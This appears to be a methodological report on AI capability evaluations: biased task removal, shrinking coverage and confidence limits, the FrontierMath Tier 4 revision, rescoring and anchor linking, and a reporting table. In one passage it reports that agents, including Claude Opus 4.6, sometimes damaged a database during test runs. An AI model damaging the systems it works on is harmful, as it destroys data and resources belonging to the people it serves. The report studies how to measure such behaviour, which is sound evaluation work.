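Choosing the rules for removing tasks after seeing the results can make a system appear to improve when it has not. Nguyen simulated a rule for deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. When the versions were equally good, the rule wrongly approved the new one in at most 1.9% of simulations. When the simulated evaluator could drop the new version's worst tasks after seeing the results, the error rate rose to 32% with 72 tasks and 41% with 200, so having more tasks did not prevent the problem. An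 evaluator who removes tasks because they no longer require the capability should therefore follow a written rule that does not depend on how well the new system did in its normal run.

### Fewer required tasks and wider limits

Lost coverage makes an evaluation less precise even when it does not bias the result. In the earlier round, the system passed 40 of 80 required tasks, and the 95% interval for its pass rate runs from about 39% to 61%. In the later round, it passed 20 of 40, and the interval widens to between 35% and 65%. The overall score does not reflect this loss because it still comes from 100 tasks, and its interval narrows slightly, from 19 points wide to 17.

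The loss matters most when a system passes nothing, as in a test for a dangerous capability that the evaluator hopes is absent. If a system passes none of *n* required tasks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true pass rate is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes none of the required tasks, the upper limit on its pass rate is 3.7% with 80 tasks, 7.2% with 40 and 13.9% with 20. A system with a pass rate above the limit would have passed at least one task more than 95% of the time. If an evaluator plans 80 required tasks but 60 crash and the system fails the other 20, counting the crashes as failures would give a limit of 3.7%. The 20 tasks that ran support a limit no lower than 13.9%.

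The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the tasks that matter, so 20 tasks run four times each can't be counted as 80 tasks. In one of Nguyen's experiments, the unchanged agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved ten, so the extra runs on those 93 tasks revealed little about how the agent would do on new ones.

Repeated runs do help when the outcome of a task varies from run to run. In the part of the study used for development, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task in which the agent sometimes damaged the database. On average, a single run of such a combination had an 80% chance of showing no damage. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task, so a single run would show no damage about 84% of the time. At that rate, even 16 runs would all show no damage about 7% of the time.

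An evaluator therefore has to decide whether they are asking about these tasks or about tasks of this kind in general. Nguyen describes a case in which the two questions have different answers. A new version of the agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the old version in 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. This is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from rerunning the same tasks, so the new version is very probably better on them. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. When Nguyen treated the projects as the sample, the p-value was 0.04, above the preset limit of 0.025, so the evidence that the gain would extend to other projects did not meet the standard.

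### A declared change: FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark can also change openly. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50.

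Coverage probably rose even though the number of tasks fell. If the review found every error and each was serious enough to invalidate the result, only 31 of the original 50 problems were sound, compared with all 43 in the new version.

The change affects scores even if a model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model solved 12 of the 48 private problems in the old version, or 25%, and all 12 are still in the new version, which has 41 private problems. Its score rises to 29%. If the model also solves three of the corrected problems, its score rises to 37%, although its ability has not changed.

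backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which covers all four tiers, reports that the correction raised scores while leaving the rankings broadly similar. A trend line that joined old scores to new ones would therefore show a jump in June 2026 that had nothing to do with better models. Epoch AI reduced this risk by giving the new version its own page and running some earlier notable models on it.

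Correcting a problem doesn't always require a new run. Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to its page for the old version. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, so models had to try it again. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10%, reasonably assuming that weaker models would have failed anyway. If that assumption was wrong for a model, its score was too low by at most one problem, or about two percentage points.

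### Rescoring and linking

The most direct way to compare two systems after a revision is to run both on the new version. This is not always possible, because developers withdraw old models and long evaluations are expensive. When it isn't, evaluators can either rescore the systems on the tasks that both versions share, or link the versions through anchors.

To rescore, the evaluator takes only the tasks that are identical in both versions and recalculates each system's score from the stored results. In Tier 4, this would leave 31 problems. The comparison doesn't depend on how hard the removed or new tasks are, but it does rest on several assumptions:

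- The tasks are unchanged and the old results were valid.
- Both systems ran under the same conditions. Epoch AI increased the limit on how much text a model could process tenfold in November 2025, so some older results would fail this test.
- The tasks still require the capability for both systems.
- The shared tasks resemble the ones that the evaluator cares about.

The last assumption is doubtful if the evaluator removed tasks because of how models performed on them, since the remaining tasks are then an unusual selection. An AI-assisted review may also find errors more easily in problems the AI can solve, which would leave undetected errors mostly in the harder ones.

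Results on individual tasks can also be unstable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems and together solved eight, so they had only four in common. One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other Epoch AI's own software, which may explain part of the difference. When two systems are compared on only 31 shared problems, a few such changes could reverse their order.

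Suppose System A took the old version and System B took the new one. If the versions share too few tasks, the evaluator can link them through anchor tasks that both systems have attempted.

| Illustration | Anchors | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 70% | Not run |
| System B | 60% | Not run | 75% |

The reported score has risen by only five points, from 70% to 75%, but B did much better than A on the anchors. The new version must be harder than the old one. To estimate how A would have done on it, the evaluator can use odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. B's odds are 1.5 on the anchors (60/40) and 3 on the new version (75/25), so its odds are twice as high on the new version. If the same is true for A:

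Odds for A on the new version = (40/60) × 2 = 1.33

These odds correspond to a pass rate of 57%. On the new version, B is therefore about 18 points better than A.

Linking needs stronger assumptions than rescoring. The odds on the new version must be twice as high for both A and B, which is plausible only if the anchors and the new tasks require much the same abilities. If the anchors test only chart reading and the new version also includes photographs, the link would fail for a system that has improved only at charts. Both systems must also take the anchors under the same conditions.

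Leaked anchors would distort the result. Suppose B's true pass rate on the anchors is 50%, but it scores 60% because it has learned some of the answers. Its true odds of passing would be three times as high on the new version as on the anchors. The correct estimate for A would then be 67% instead of 57%, and B's advantage would be eight points instead of 18. Running the anchors in the removal condition can reveal the leak.

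Linking can also be imprecise. If A's 40% comes from 20 passes on 50 anchors, the 95% interval for that pass rate is about 28% to 54%. Carrying that interval through the calculation gives a range of 43% to 70% for A on the new version, before allowing for uncertainty about B.

### A table for reporting results

An evaluator can report most of the necessary information in about ten lines. The table below does this for the three rounds of the 100-task illustration, assuming that the 20 undetermined tasks in the third round all require the capability. Each round also includes 50 separate anchor tasks.

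| Illustration | Earlier round | Later round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks intended | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks with valid results | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Valid tasks with exposure | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Valid tasks that require the capability: estimate (possible range) | 80 (40–82) | 40 (20–46) | 60 (30–62) |
| Estimated coverage | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Normal score on valid tasks | 58% | 74% | 60% |
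| Removal score on the same tasks | 18% | 54% | 22.5% |
| Anchors passed, normal run | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Anchors passed, capability removed | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Bounds on the score for all intended tasks | 58% | 74% | 48–68% |

The report should also state the question the evaluator is using the score to answer, the rule for excluding runs, and the date the evaluator finalized that rule. Publishing the results for each task with the table would let readers apply a different exclusion rule.

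If the evaluation has several kinds of tasks, each kind needs its own counts. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) do this for a benchmark of agents that write their own software tools. They could reliably check 51 of the 64 tasks (80%) they meant to grade in the main analysis. They left the other 13 out of the score and reported the counts by type. The checks covered all eight tasks that test whether earlier abilities still work, but only four of the eight that require combining several tools. The counts by type therefore show that the score contains little evidence about how well agents combine tools, which the overall figure of 80% would have hidden.
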